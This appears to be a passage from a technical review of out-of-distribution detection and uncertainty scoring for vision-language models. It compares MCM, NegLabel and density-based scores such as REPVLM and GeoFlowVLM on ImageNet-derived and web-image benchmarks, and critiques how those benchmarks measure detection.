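A user who sorts an archive into "tabby cat", "Siberian husky" and "Eskimo dog" wants to know whether each image shows one of these three animals. The classifier should label a pencil sketch of a tabby, but all three labels would be wrong for a sharp photograph of a penguin. A density score may well rate the sketch as more unusual than the photograph, since web collections hold far more photographs than pencil sketches. The penguin's score also stays the same if the user adds "penguin" to the list.

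On the rival view, whether an image is out of distribution (OOD) depends on the list of labels in use. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022) define OOD images relative to the classes of the task, not to the data used in pretraining, in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*. A penguin photograph is therefore OOD for a user whose labels don't include penguins, even if CLIP learned from thousands of penguin photographs and has low epistemic uncertainty about this one.

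### Maximum concept matching

Ming and colleagues' detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), needs only the class names. Its score is the highest softmax probability over the $K$ class texts:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(z) = \max_k \frac{\exp(\langle z, t_k\rangle/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(\langle z, t_j\rangle/\tau)}$$

A high score means in-distribution, so it runs in the opposite direction to the uncertainty scores. The formula is the same as for ordinary zero-shot probabilities, but MCM uses a temperature of 1 instead of something near 0.01. At that temperature the softmax is almost linear. If $s_{\max}$ is the highest similarity and $\bar s$ the average over all classes, then

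$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\,(1 + s_{\max} - \bar s)$$

MCM therefore ranks images by how far the best match rises above the average match. At a temperature of 0.01, the lead over the second-best match matters most. Here are four images with invented similarities:

| Image | Tabby cat | Siberian husky | Eskimo dog | Score at τ = 1 | Score at τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat, sketch | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.354 | 0.9998 |
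| Siberian husky, photograph | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.347 | 0.731 |
| Penguin, photograph | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.339 | 0.844 |
| Smudge | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.354 | 0.9998 |

At the low temperature, the husky scores below the penguin because "Eskimo dog" fits it almost as well as the right label. At a temperature of 1, the order is correct. But the smudge gets the same score as the sketch at any temperature, because its similarities are all 0.12 lower than the sketch's and the softmax depends only on the differences between an image's similarities. MCM works if OOD images match all the class names about equally badly. Ming and colleagues state this as an assumption, and the similarities they plot for CLIP roughly fit it.

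They tested MCM with four sets of OOD images: plants from iNaturalist, two collections of scenes, and textures. None of the OOD classes overlapped with the in-distribution ones. FPR95 here is the share of OOD images accepted along with 95% of the in-distribution ones. The averages for a base-size CLIP model were:

| In-distribution set | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ImageNet classes | 0.998 | 0.3% |
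| 20 ImageNet classes | 0.993 | 2.6% |
| 100 ImageNet classes | 0.945 | 32.6% |
| All 1,000 ImageNet classes | 0.908 | 42.7% |

With a longer list, an unlisted object is more likely to resemble some class on it. The softmax does help, because using the highest raw similarity as the score instead gave an FPR95 of 69.1% on the full list. A larger CLIP model raised MCM's AUROC to 0.915. Ming and colleagues say this beats methods that need training, but in their results an energy score computed from the classifier's raw outputs reached 0.935 on a fine-tuned version of the same model.

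They also prove that the softmax can't raise the false-positive rate if the temperature is above a certain bound, which they estimate at 0.65 for 100 classes. The estimate is sensitive to rounding because it uses a detection threshold rounded to 0.011. A threshold of 0.0106 would put the bound at 1.05, above the temperature they use, so the measured improvement is better evidence than the theorem.

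The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, allowing for the directions in which features usually vary. Like DDU's density score, it uses image features alone. On the full ImageNet list its AUROC was 0.731, against 0.908 for MCM with the same encoder. In one test where the OOD classes resembled the listed ones, as wolves resemble dogs, it accepted 78% of the OOD images and MCM accepted 5%. It did better than MCM in a test where the OOD images shared the watery backgrounds of the bird photographs, accepting 2.2% against 5.9%. Unusual image features can therefore help detect OOD images, but in most of these tests comparing images with the class names worked much better.

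### Negative labels

The penguin's best label is "Siberian husky" only because the list offers nothing better. NegLabel, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, propose, supplies alternatives:

1. Take tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a lexical database.
2. Compare each word's text embedding with those of all the class names.
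3. Keep the 10,000 words that lie furthest from the class names. The distance is the 5th percentile of a word's distances to the classes, so one odd class name can't rule out a useful word.
4. Score an image by the share of the softmax that goes to the listed classes.

With $M$ negative labels whose text embeddings are $\tilde t_j$, the score is

$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(z) = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\langle z, t_k\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\langle z, t_k\rangle/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\langle z, \tilde t_j\rangle/\tau}}$$

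Suppose there are only two negative labels, "seabird" and "blueprint", and the temperature is 0.01. The similarities to the three class names are unchanged.

| Image | Seabird | Blueprint | NegLabel score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabby cat, sketch | 0.14 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Siberian husky, photograph | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Penguin, photograph | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| Smudge | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.27 |

The husky's resemblance to an Eskimo dog no longer lowers its score, because the numerator adds up all the listed classes. The smudge scores low because it matches "blueprint" slightly better than any animal label.

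The score depends, however, on which negative labels are chosen. If they included "drawing" and the sketch had a similarity of 0.29 to it, the sketch's score would fall from 1.00 to 0.12. "Drawing" is not close in meaning to any animal, so the selection rule might well keep it. Jiang and colleagues limit this effect by splitting the negative labels into groups and averaging the groups' scores. With ten groups, "drawing" would lower only one group's score, and the sketch would still score 0.91.

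A longer list of negative labels makes it easier to tell OOD images from in-distribution ones. Suppose an in-distribution image matches each negative label with a probability of 1% and an OOD image with a probability of 1.5%. With 100 labels, the expected numbers of matches are 1 and 1.5, and chance easily hides the difference. With 10,000 labels, they are 100 and 150, about four standard deviations apart. This calculation assumes that matches are independent, but an image that matches "seabird" will probably match "waterfowl" too, so the real gain from extra labels is smaller.

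On the ImageNet-1K benchmark, NegLabel reached an AUROC of 0.942 and an FPR95 of 25.4%. Later detectors mostly change how the words are chosen. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) argues that rules of thumb like NegLabel's miss semantic relationships and let through words that are not true negatives. It corrects for this bias and claims state-of-the-art results on several benchmarks. *NegAS* (2026), which is about finding objects within images, gets candidate words from a language model and keeps those with the lowest minimum similarity to the class names. Taken literally, that rule could keep "kitten" when the classes are "cat" and "truck", because "kitten" is far from "truck" even though it is close to "cat".

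High scores on the usual ImageNet test are also weak evidence of how well a method handles difficult cases. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) note in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark of about 40 detection methods, that most OOD sets in the literature are easy. They add harder ones, including 980 categories from the larger ImageNet-21K collection. With an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the best method they tested had an AUROC of 0.957 on the easy sets and 0.782 on the hard ones.

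### The status of ImageNet-R

REPVLM's test uses ImageNet-R, the set of renditions, as near-OOD data. Zhang and colleagues count it as in-distribution, together with artificially corrupted images and a newly collected set of photographs, because the labels still apply. For example, a blurry image of a dog still fits the label "dog". They call the combined task "full-spectrum" detection, in which a detector should accept ordinary and shifted images of the listed classes and reject everything else. They report that this is a significant challenge for all current approaches.

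Counting renditions as out of distribution can reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a test has 100 ordinary photographs, 100 renditions and 100 photographs of unlisted objects. Both detectors flag 5 of the ordinary photographs and 80 of the photographs of unlisted objects, but detector A flags 70 of the renditions and detector B flags 10.

| Status of the renditions | A: OOD caught | A: false alarms | B: OOD caught | B: false alarms |
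|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD | 75% | 5% | 45% | 5% |
| In-distribution | 80% | 37.5% | 80% | 7.5% |

Detector A is clearly better under REPVLM's definition and clearly worse under OpenOOD's, though both detectors are unchanged. A high AUROC for ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-R thus shows that a score is sensitive to style. Whether that is a success depends on what the user wants to do with the flagged images.

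Researchers have changed their minds before about whether covariate-shifted images are OOD. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) traces the first use of covariate shift in OOD detection to Generalized ODIN, a method whose evaluation counted all shifted images as OOD. Later benchmarks counted them all as in-distribution. A third option, failure detection, counts a shifted image as in-distribution only if the classifier labels it correctly, so a detector is not penalized for rejecting a cartoon that the classifier mislabels. The question is still unsettled. *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) counts ObjectNet's oddly posed objects as in-distribution in its main experiments, but calls renditions and sketches "closed-set OOD data" in a variant.

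OpenOOD is not entirely consistent either. Its benchmark uses labels to decide what is OOD, but Zhang and colleagues formally define a distribution as OOD if nearly all of it lies in a region where the reference distribution has practically no probability. If ImageNet-1K held no embroideries, a set of embroidered cats would be OOD by that definition, whatever their labels.

For a zero-shot classifier, it makes more sense to define out of distribution (OOD) by the labels in use, because rejecting a cartoon that the classifier labels correctly loses a right answer. REPVLM is meant to measure what the encoder doesn't know, which could justify defining OOD without the labels. But then the reference should be the encoder's training data, which almost certainly includes plenty of paintings and cartoons, so the theory behind REPVLM gives no clear reason to call them OOD.

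A detector can react to a change in style even when the definition of OOD excludes such changes. *ImageNet-OOD* reports that all the detectors it compared reacted to covariate shift, both in renditions and in corrupted images.

### The "wrong questions" argument

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) criticize both sides of this dispute. They argue that detectors test whether an image has unusual features or an uncertain label, and that neither means the image comes from a different distribution.

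The case against using unusual features to detect OOD inputs starts with a classifier trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Its training didn't require it to separate dogs from cats, so its features for dogs overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of just 0.537. Even when the features do contain the difference, the directions in feature space that show it aren't known in advance. Choosing the most useful directions raised the AUROC on an ImageNet test by more than 10 points on average, but this required the OOD images themselves, and directions that suited one OOD set worked less well for others.

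To study uncertain labels, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that show several objects from the label list. These photographs are in-distribution by construction, but classifiers are unsure how to label them. Label uncertainty separated them from images of unlisted classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. A classifier also failed in the opposite way, by being as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary photographs.

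The first objection is weaker against CLIP, which learned from captions about both dogs and cats and so can tell them apart even when the user lists only "cat". However, Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2, a large model pretrained on web images. On a difficult test, even a classifier trained on both in-distribution and OOD features fell more than 0.05 short of a perfect AUROC. They call this error irreducible, but the classifier was linear, so a nonlinear detector might do better. The objection about choosing directions applies fully to CLIP.

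Density has a separate problem. What a user wants to know is the odds that an image is OOD, and by Bayes' rule these are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD}\mid x)}{P(\text{ID}\mid x)} = \frac{p(x\mid \text{OOD})}{p(x\mid \text{ID})}\cdot\frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

A density score uses only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$, so it ignores where OOD inputs tend to fall. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with inputs that are single numbers. In-distribution and OOD inputs follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 respectively, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model rates −2 and 2 as equally unusual, although OOD inputs are far more likely to be near 2, and its AUROC is 0.855. A badly wrong model centred far to the left rates larger numbers as more unusual and reaches an AUROC of 0.921.

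That wrong model has the higher AUROC only because the OOD inputs happen to lie on the right. If half of them lay around −2 instead, its AUROC would drop to 0.5, while that of the correct density would stay at 0.855. The example therefore shows that density is not the best score for a known kind of OOD input, but not that a better score exists when the OOD inputs could be anything. On the hypersphere, density gives exactly the right ranking if OOD embeddings are spread evenly over the surface, since $p(x \mid \text{OOD})$ is then constant. Real OOD embeddings are not spread evenly; satellite images, for example, resemble one another and form clusters.

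Li and colleagues' experiments are harder to rebut. They fitted Gaussians to the features of ImageNet images, then worsened the fit by replacing the measured covariances step by step with a generic one. OOD detection improved at every step. GeoFlowVLM is further evidence that a good density estimate does not guarantee good detection, since its better-fitting image density did not make it a better OOD detector than REPVLM overall.

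They also object to epistemic uncertainty because, with unlimited in-distribution data, the posterior shrinks to a single model and the uncertainty vanishes, even though OOD images still exist. They applied a Laplace approximation to the last layer of a classifier and found that detection got worse as the training set grew. But they scored images by their softmax probabilities, which barely change once the variance is small. The variance itself might still rank images correctly. Suppose the features of $n$ training images vary a hundred times as much in one direction as in another, and the prior has precision 1. The variances are then $1/(n+1)$ for an image along the common direction and $1/(0.01n+1)$ for one along the rare direction. Both shrink as $n$ grows, but the second goes from about 50 times the first with 100 training images to 99 times with 10,000.

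The conceptual objection survives this. A model can be certain about a penguin, and the penguin can still be missing from the list.

NegLabel comes closer than the other scores to the odds in Bayes' rule, because its negative words stand in for the OOD images. Li and colleagues tested a related idea by adding an "unseen" class to a classifier trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unseen examples. The classifier then recognised bottles and cans as unseen, but not hamsters and mice, which look more like porcupines. NegLabel's ten thousand negative words cover far more kinds of object than those two examples, but it still depends on having a negative word that fits the image better than the labels in use do.

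### Uses without a label list

MCM and NegLabel need class names to score an input. But people search a photo collection by typing a sentence, and the collection may have no classes. A density score needs only the embedding, so it can be computed for a photograph when it enters the collection and for a query when it arrives.

Ju and colleagues argue that uncertainty should depend only on the input and the state of the model. They criticize an earlier score for uncertainty in retrieval because it varies with the batch of candidates. MCM fails their requirement by design, since adding a class name changes the score of every image. REPVLM doesn't fully meet it either, because its score depends on the proxy dataset.

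Data cleaning is the clearest case for a score that does not depend on labels. A collection of captioned web images has no list of permitted classes, and the aim is to remove damaged or meaningless items. When Ju and colleagues ranked such data by REPVLM's score, the most uncertain examples included heavily blurred images and nonsensical content. They suggest that removing such items before training could improve future models, but they did not train a model on the cleaned data. They also recommend human review instead of automatic deletion where fairness or safety matters, because a rare image can be valid.

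A classifier could also use both kinds of score. A density score might flag the smudge that MCM wrongly scores as a cat, and NegLabel might flag the penguin that a density score accepts. REPVLM's experiments include neither MCM nor NegLabel, so they don't measure how much either would add.

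## Do the scores separate shifted, outlying and noisy images from familiar ones?

A density score can screen unlabeled images, but only if unfamiliar images score higher than familiar ones. Both Uppsala papers test whether they do. Ju and colleagues plot REPVLM's result as curves, while Nautiyal and colleagues give error rates for REPVLM, GeoFlowVLM and ProbVLM on the same images. Those error rates show that a score can have a respectable AUROC and still wrongly flag nearly every familiar image as unfamiliar.

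### Renditions and satellite images

In this test, REPVLM scores each image by the negative log-density of its embedding from a small CLIP model. The familiar images are ImageNet-1K photographs. The near-OOD images are ImageNet-R renditions, which OpenOOD would count as in-distribution, and the far-OOD images are EuroSAT satellite pictures.

Ju and colleagues plot the score distribution for each of the three sets, along with receiver operating characteristic (ROC) and precision-recall curves. The ROC curve plots the share of OOD images caught against the share of ID images wrongly flagged at each threshold. The precision-recall curve plots precision, the share of flagged images that are OOD, against recall, the share of OOD images caught.

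The REPVLM paper calls the detection performance robust and says that OOD images "consistently reside in the low-density regions". But its account of the test gives no AUROC and mentions no other method, so it can't support the claim in the paper's conclusion that REPVLM significantly outperforms existing baselines at OOD detection. The GeoFlowVLM paper later compared REPVLM with one baseline, ProbVLM.

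Precision-recall curves also need care because precision depends on how many OOD images the test contains. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the OOD images and wrongly flags 10% of the familiar photographs. On a test with 50,000 ImageNet-1K photographs and 30,000 renditions, it flags 5,000 photographs and 28,500 renditions, so its precision is 85%. If EuroSAT's 5,400 satellite images replace the renditions, it flags the same 5,000 photographs but only 5,130 OOD images, and its precision drops to 51% even though it separates the two groups equally well.

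The satellite pictures may also be easy to detect because they are blurry. EuroSAT's images are only 64 pixels wide and blur when enlarged to the encoder's input size, so a score that reacted to blur alone could separate them from ImageNet's sharper photographs.

### Five collections against ordinary web images

Nautiyal and colleagues trained every method on 990,000 web images from CC1M and used the 10,000 they had held back as the familiar images. They compared these with 10,000 images from each of five other collections. They ran this comparison for a large CLIP model and a large SigLIP model, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

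REPVLM and GeoFlowVLM both used the density of the image embedding alone, and ProbVLM used its dropout variance. The average AUROCs were:

| OOD set | REPVLM, CLIP | GeoFlowVLM, CLIP | ProbVLM, CLIP | REPVLM, SigLIP | ProbVLM, SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | 0.722 | 0.704 | 0.560 | 0.741 | 0.597 |
| Food-101 | 0.793 | 0.812 | 0.656 | 0.753 | 0.596 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.835 | 0.810 | 0.694 | 0.790 | 0.720 |
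| ObjectNet | 0.873 | 0.864 | 0.663 | 0.832 | 0.738 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.994 | 0.984 | 0.957 | 0.798 | 0.589 |

With SigLIP, GeoFlowVLM's AUROC stayed within 0.04 of REPVLM's on every set. It scored higher on ImageNet-R, Food-101 and ObjectNet and lower on the other two. Overall, REPVLM scored higher in six of the ten comparisons and GeoFlowVLM in four, even though GeoFlowVLM's density fits the reference images better.

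ProbVLM came last every time. Its AUROC was between 0.04 and 0.21 below REPVLM's, and on ImageNet-1K with CLIP it was not far above chance. This is reasonable evidence that density detects unfamiliar images better than dropout in a small adapter. The evidence would be stronger from an independent team, because the researchers who ran the test had designed both density methods and took several of ProbVLM's training settings from the code they had released with REPVLM. They had less reason to favour REPVLM over GeoFlowVLM, their newer method, so REPVLM's small lead with CLIP is more credible.

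The order of the sets mostly makes sense. Ordinary ImageNet photographs are the hardest to tell from web images, and the renditions are easier. ObjectNet is easier still, although it consists of photographs. The web is full of cartoons and paintings but probably has few pictures of a frying pan lying upside down on a bed, so such a photograph can look less like the reference data than a drawing does.

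### What the design measures

An AUROC of 0.5 on ImageNet-1K isn't necessarily worse than a higher one, because many users would want the score to treat ImageNet's photographs of common objects as familiar. This test counts any image from outside CC1M as out-of-distribution, so a perfect detector would flag every ImageNet photograph. A score can therefore do well by reacting to how a collection was put together. For example, ImageNet's photographs mostly show a single object in the middle of the frame, and web images often don't.

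The AUROC of 0.835 for the renditions in ImageNet-R also reflects whatever already distinguishes ImageNet photographs from web images, which alone gives an AUROC of 0.722. The artistic style must therefore add less than 0.835 suggests.

A rough calculation gives an idea of its size. Suppose REPVLM's scores for web images, ImageNet photographs and renditions follow three bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of $A$ then puts the centres of two curves

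$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$$

standard deviations apart, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With CLIP, ImageNet photographs lie 0.83 standard deviations above the web images and renditions lie 1.38 above them. The renditions are therefore 0.55 above the photographs, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.65. With SigLIP the same calculation gives 0.56.

These are the two sets that Ju and colleagues compare in their near-OOD test. They used a smaller CLIP model, and real scores don't follow exact bell curves, so 0.65 can't replace the number they don't report. But it suggests that the scores of photographs and renditions may overlap a good deal.

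### What it costs to catch 95% of the OOD images

A score needs a threshold before it can be used to flag images. FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images. With CLIP, REPVLM's FPR95 on ObjectNet is 0.898, so catching 9,500 of the 10,000 ObjectNet images means also flagging 8,980 of the 10,000 familiar ones. Of the 18,480 flagged images, 51% are OOD, compared with 50% before screening.

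The table below converts the other FPR95 values into the same kind of count. The last row shows a score that ranks images at random, which has to flag 95% of all images.

| OOD set and encoder | REPVLM | GeoFlowVLM | ProbVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, CLIP | 8,840 | 9,160 | 9,660 |
| Food-101, CLIP | 9,830 | 9,870 | 9,880 |
| ObjectNet, CLIP | 8,980 | 9,350 | 9,870 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 70 | 470 | 2,920 |
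| Food-101, SigLIP | 9,790 | 9,800 | 9,870 |
| ObjectNet, SigLIP | 9,170 | 8,940 | 9,290 |
| CIFAR-100, SigLIP | 9,310 | 9,260 | 9,330 |
| Random score | 9,500 | 9,500 | 9,500 |

On ImageNet-R, all three methods wrongly flag at least 7,500 familiar images, whichever encoder is used. The number of false alarms is acceptable only on CIFAR-100 with CLIP.

The consequences are worse when OOD images are rare, as they usually are in practice. Suppose a collection of 10,000 images contains 100 like ObjectNet's and the rest are ordinary web images. REPVLM with CLIP would catch 95 of the 100 but also flag about 8,890 ordinary images, so someone would have to look through nearly 9,000 images to find those 95. If the 100 were like CIFAR-100's images, the detector would flag only about 69 ordinary ones, and most of the flagged images would be OOD.

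On Food-101, the strangest case, REPVLM with CLIP has an AUROC of 0.793 but raises more false alarms than a random score. This can happen because FPR95 depends on the lowest-scoring 5% of the OOD images. Suppose that a tenth of the food photographs score lower than every familiar image and that the rest outrank a familiar image in 90% of pairs. The AUROC is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. But to catch 95% of the food, the threshold has to be below the score of every familiar image, so all of them are flagged and the FPR95 is 100%.

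The real food photographs seem to behave similarly. At least 5% of them score as more typical of the web than about 98% of web images do. This may be because CC1M contains many similar pictures of plated meals, which would make that region very dense.

ObjectNet shows a milder version of this. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.873 would correspond to an FPR95 of about 51%, but the measured value is 90%. The 500 ObjectNet images that REPVLM misses all score as low as the most typical tenth of the web images. These are the worst kind of miss for a user, who can't tell from the score that the images are unusual.

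Judging the scores by FPR95 alone would be unfair. A user who can check only a few images would set a much higher threshold, and a score with an AUROC above 0.8 could still be useful at that threshold. The most relevant number for that user would be the share of OOD images caught when the detector flags, say, 5% of the familiar ones. Nautiyal and colleagues do not report it, and it can't be calculated from AUROC and FPR95. But for a system that has to catch nearly every unfamiliar image, the scores are close to useless on ordinary-sized photographs.

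### The exception of CIFAR-100

With CLIP, REPVLM separates CIFAR-100 from web images almost perfectly, the most impressive result in the test. As with EuroSAT, low resolution may explain it. CIFAR-100 contains ordinary photographs of common things such as apples, bicycles and wolves, but they are only 32 pixels on each side and have to be enlarged sevenfold to 224. Nautiyal and colleagues had removed every image less than 224 pixels wide or high from CC1M, so no reference image was nearly as small.

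On this reading, the result shows that the score can detect low image quality. That is useful, but it is weak evidence that the score detects unfamiliar objects or scenes. A simple control would be to shrink the held-out web images to 32 pixels, enlarge them again and compute their scores. If they scored as high as CIFAR-100, resolution would explain the result. The GeoFlowVLM paper reports no such control.

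The result also depends heavily on the encoder. REPVLM's AUROC on CIFAR-100 falls from 0.994 with CLIP to 0.798 with SigLIP, and its false alarms rise from 70 to 9,310 in 10,000. The SigLIP model takes 384-pixel images, so the same pictures are enlarged twelvefold. The enlarged pictures should be at least as unnatural as the ones CLIP receives, but SigLIP apparently does not place them as far from ordinary images. A detector tested with one encoder may fail with another, even on the images it detected best.

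### Outliers in web data

A density score is more naturally suited to finding damaged or meaningless items in a large image collection than to separating two benchmarks. Ju and colleagues demonstrate this use by plotting the distribution of scores and showing some of the most uncertain examples, including heavily blurred images. This is the only one of these experiments that includes text as well as images.

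These examples show that some defective images get very high scores. They don't show what share of high-scoring images are defective, or what share of defective images score high. Suppose a collection of a million images has 10,000 defective ones, and a curator removes the 10,000 with the highest scores. If 2,000 of these are defective, there are more than enough to fill a figure with blurred pictures, but the curator has removed 8,000 good images and kept 8,000 defective ones. To find out whether the scores do better than this, someone would have to label random samples from the top of the ranking and from the rest, without seeing the scores.

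Some junk images should get low scores. When a website removes a picture, it often serves a placeholder that reads "image not available". A careless crawl can collect thousands of copies, which all land at nearly the same point. If the reference data contain them, the density there is very high, and the placeholder is scored as one of the most familiar images. Removing duplicates first would solve this problem. More generally, a density score can miss defects that are common in the reference data, although it finds rare ones.

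Ju and colleagues write that the quality of the estimated density depends on how clean the proxy dataset is, and they use this to explain why REPVLM's lead at finding mistakes narrows when they fit it to LAION. Someone who wants to clean a messy collection therefore needs a fairly clean reference set first. The paper also says automatic filtering can improve models "without the need of expensive manual verification", which conflicts with its own recommendation of human review.

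The scores are fast to compute. On one modern graphics processor, Nautiyal and colleagues measured 0.22 milliseconds per image for GeoFlowVLM's image density and 0.24 for the REPVLM score they used in classification. At that speed, scoring a million images takes about four minutes once the embeddings exist, compared with about 14 seconds for ProbVLM.

### Noise and damage

The cleanest way to test a score on noise is to damage familiar images and compare each damaged copy's score with the original's. Both images show the same subject, so any change in the score must come from the damage.

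When Upadhyay and colleagues tested ProbVLM on masked inputs, mean uncertainty rose steadily with the amount of masking for all three CLIP image encoders and for the text encoder. They didn't report a detection rate, and a higher mean doesn't guarantee that a detector can pick out the damaged images. If masking raises the average score from 10 to 11 and individual scores typically vary by 1, the AUROC is 0.76. If they vary by 5, it is only 0.56.

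The other evidence is similarly indirect. BayesVLM's demonstration with grey squares used only one picture. ICPE's test on artificially corrupted ImageNet photographs used many images and reported a proper AUROC, but that AUROC measured how well the score separated CLIP's wrong labels from its right ones, not corrupted images from uncorrupted ones. A score can therefore do well on this test without responding to corruption at all.

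Neither of the Uppsala papers applies graded blur, noise or compression to familiar images. Their nearest results are the blurred examples in REPVLM's data-cleaning demonstration and the CIFAR-100 images in GeoFlowVLM's test. These results make it plausible that density reacts to severe blur, at least with CLIP, but they don't show how severe the blur has to be or whether the score reacts to sensor noise or a smeared lens. They also don't show whether the score rises before CLIP starts to mislabel the images, which matters because a warning would be of little help if it came only when a picture was beyond recognition.

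### Methods and images missing from the comparison

In GeoFlowVLM's test, Nautiyal and colleagues compared only methods that train a probabilistic model on finished embeddings. This excluded Monte Carlo dropout in the full encoder, which needs access to the encoder's internal layers, and BayesVLM, which needs the features before the encoder's last layer. ProbVLM's poor result is therefore no evidence against dropout in the encoder. ProbVLM's adapter receives only the final embedding, while dropout in the encoder disturbs the whole computation from pixels to embedding, so the two could react to quite different images.

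Nautiyal and colleagues also excluded methods that need no training, which seems to rule out simple density scores such as conformity and whitened CLIP. Both scores work on finished embeddings and need very little compute, so they are the natural baselines for a flow that took hundreds of thousands of training steps. If the cosine with the mean embedding separated ObjectNet from web images with an AUROC of 0.87, the flow would have added nothing to detection. REPVLM's lead over ProbVLM doesn't show whether the flow improves on these simple scores, because ProbVLM is a different kind of score and a weak competitor.

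The test also leaves out some kinds of images. ImageNet-R includes some sketches, but the test does not use ImageNet-Sketch, which would test the scores on sketches alone. It also has no satellite images. Only REPVLM's test includes the satellite dataset EuroSAT, and it reports no AUROC for it. Both flows can score sentences as easily as images, but neither paper measures how well they separate unfamiliar or garbled captions from ordinary ones.

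## Do the scores find the model's mistakes on renditions, sketches and unusual views?

Rejecting an unfamiliar drawing helps only if CLIP would have mislabelled it. Ju and colleagues therefore also test REPVLM on selective classification, which measures CLIP's accuracy on the images left after rejection. The tests include ImageNet-R's renditions, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet's unusual views, with ordinary ImageNet-1K photographs for reference.

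Both Uppsala papers rank each test set separately, so a sketch is compared only with other sketches. Their results therefore measure only how well a score finds mistakes within a test set, which is harder than raising accuracy on a mixed collection. Suppose CLIP labels 67% of 10,000 photographs correctly and 53% of 10,000 sketches. Rejecting every sketch raises the accuracy from 60% to 67%, even if the score can't tell a mislabelled sketch from a correctly labelled one.

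### Seven scores with a small CLIP model

The main experiment uses ViT-B/32, a small CLIP model. Ju and colleagues fitted the scores that need reference data to 500,000 image-caption pairs and repeated everything with five random seeds. With Conceptual Captions as the proxy dataset, the average Acc@90 (the accuracy on the 10% of images that remain at the end) was:

| Score | ImageNet-1K | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet | ImageNet-Sketch |
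|---|---|---|---|---|
| REPVLM | 0.733 | 0.885 | 0.746 | 0.656 |
| Conformity | 0.704 | 0.788 | 0.693 | 0.672 |
| Whitened CLIP | 0.674 | 0.792 | 0.714 | 0.661 |
| Embedding norm | 0.672 | 0.755 | 0.676 | 0.664 |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.658 | 0.780 | 0.585 | 0.469 |
| MC dropout | 0.710 | 0.820 | 0.543 | 0.614 |
| ProbVLM | 0.661 | 0.787 | 0.559 | 0.606 |

REPVLM does best on the renditions. The model mislabels about 345 of the 3,000 images REPVLM keeps, compared with 540 for MC dropout, the second-best method. REPVLM also leads on ObjectNet, by 3 points over whitened CLIP and about 20 over MC dropout.

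REPVLM comes fourth on sketches. Conformity, which only compares an embedding with the average embedding, does better, and so does the embedding norm, which needs no reference data. The gap between conformity and REPVLM is about 80 correct labels among the 5,089 remaining sketches. This gap is small enough that the choice of test images could affect it, and repeating the training with new seeds doesn't measure that effect.

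These figures mean little without the accuracy before rejection, which Ju and colleagues plot but don't tabulate. Their table of Spearman correlations puts an upper limit on it. If a score's correlation is exactly 1.000, accuracy rises at every step, so the accuracy before rejection must be below that score's Acc@90. Across all proxies, the lowest such Acc@90 is 0.686 on ImageNet-1K, 0.788 on ImageNet-R, 0.662 on ObjectNet and 0.606 on sketches. REPVLM with Conceptual Captions therefore gains at least 10 points on ImageNet-R, 8 on ObjectNet and 5 each on ImageNet-1K and sketches.

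On ImageNet-1K the true gain is probably not much larger than that. ProbVLM and the Gaussian mixture barely separate wrong labels from correct ones there, and both end at an accuracy of about 0.66, so CLIP's accuracy before any images are rejected is probably about two thirds. If so, rejecting nine images in ten reduces the share of wrong labels from roughly 33% to 27%.

The Gaussian mixture performs badly on sketches. CLIP's accuracy on the remaining images falls almost steadily as the mixture rejects more of them, so the sketches it rates as most familiar are the ones CLIP mislabels most often. Like REPVLM, the mixture estimates embedding density, and both are fitted to the same data. Ju and colleagues attribute such differences to the quality of the density estimate, arguing that better estimates find more errors. They rank REPVLM first among the density-based methods, whitened CLIP and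 conformity roughly level behind it, and the mixture last.

That explanation is plausible for the mixture but doesn't account for the results on the sketches as a whole, where conformity and whitened CLIP beat the more flexible flow. The REPVLM paper also infers how well the simpler methods fit held-out embeddings from their design, without measuring it, so the results can't show that quality of fit explains the ranking.

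### Other proxy datasets

Ju and colleagues repeated the experiment with DataComp and LAION as the proxy. The embedding norm and MC dropout use no proxy, so their results stay the same. The others change:

| Test set | Proxy | REPVLM | Conformity | Whitened CLIP | Gaussian mixture | ProbVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | DataComp | 0.725 | 0.686 | 0.673 | 0.666 | 0.664 |
| | LAION | 0.730 | 0.713 | 0.678 | 0.679 | 0.670 |
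| ImageNet-R | DataComp | 0.868 | 0.759 | 0.794 | 0.773 | 0.770 |
| | LAION | 0.875 | 0.830 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.756 |
| ObjectNet | DataComp | 0.699 | 0.662 | 0.709 | 0.663 | 0.527 |
| | LAION | 0.728 | 0.784 | 0.708 | 0.650 | 0.490 |
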